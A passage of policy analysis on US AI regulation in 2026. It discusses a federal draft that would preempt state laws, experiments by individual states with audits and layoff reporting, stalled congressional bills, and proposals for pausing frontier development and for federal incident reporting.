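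Other states are trying different ideas. Connecticut now requires employers that announce mass layoffs to report whether AI played a part, and the federal draft includes a similar requirement. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors, while Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them. In a few years, Congress could learn from Illinois whether unlicensed auditors are too lenient with the companies that pay them, as Bullock predicts.

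A large developer will probably use the same safety practices in every state, so comparing Illinois residents with Indiana residents can't measure the effect of Illinois's law. It is easier to learn from the states whether a rule is workable than whether it prevents catastrophes.

Under the draft, state attorneys general could ask to receive incident and audit reports, and could sue companies that broke the federal rules. They would therefore learn about dangers during the ban, but their states could not pass laws specifically against unregulated dangers in model development.

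Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that control over use is a poor substitute for control over development, because the core safety work, such as fixing a biased or dangerous model, happens during development. An employer that buys hiring software cannot retrain the model inside it, but a state could forbid the employer to use biased software, which would give the software's maker a strong reason to fix it. This pressure works best when buyers can detect the fault and refuse the product, and works poorly for a rare catastrophic failure that no buyer could find by testing.

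A freeze also prevents states from responding to new information, which leaves the response to Congress, whose recent record on AI is poor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of the bills would have required advanced AI developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

Supporters of preemption can answer that Congress would agree more easily if it could offer companies relief from state laws, and the June draft is some evidence for this. By the same reasoning, Congress weakens its bargaining position if it freezes state laws first and leaves federal duties for later.

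### Stalled bills at the end of 2026

The Senate draft of September 2026 paired preemption with a federal power to block unsafe models, but it stalled. By the last week before senators left for the midterm campaign, Congress was likely to pass at most a fairly weak measure on AI's electricity costs before the elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose a time limit on AI developers rather than states. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Each wait would begin when a model's abilities jumped, so the number of waits would depend on how fast AI advanced, and officials would have to decide what counts as "much stronger". Amodei also proposed required risk assessments, outside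 testing and government power to block risky training.

On 19 November, three House members from both parties published another outline for AI legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In early December, states could still regulate AI, subject to the lawsuits that the December 2025 order encourages.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. If the next Congress takes up the June draft, it will need to change the due date for the first yearly reports as well as the year in the title. The draft's three-year term runs from enactment, but those reports are due on 1 January 2028 regardless of when it becomes law. If it became law on 1 July 2027, the Center would have until 28 December to open its channel for incident reports, and its first report on those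 incidents would be due four days later.
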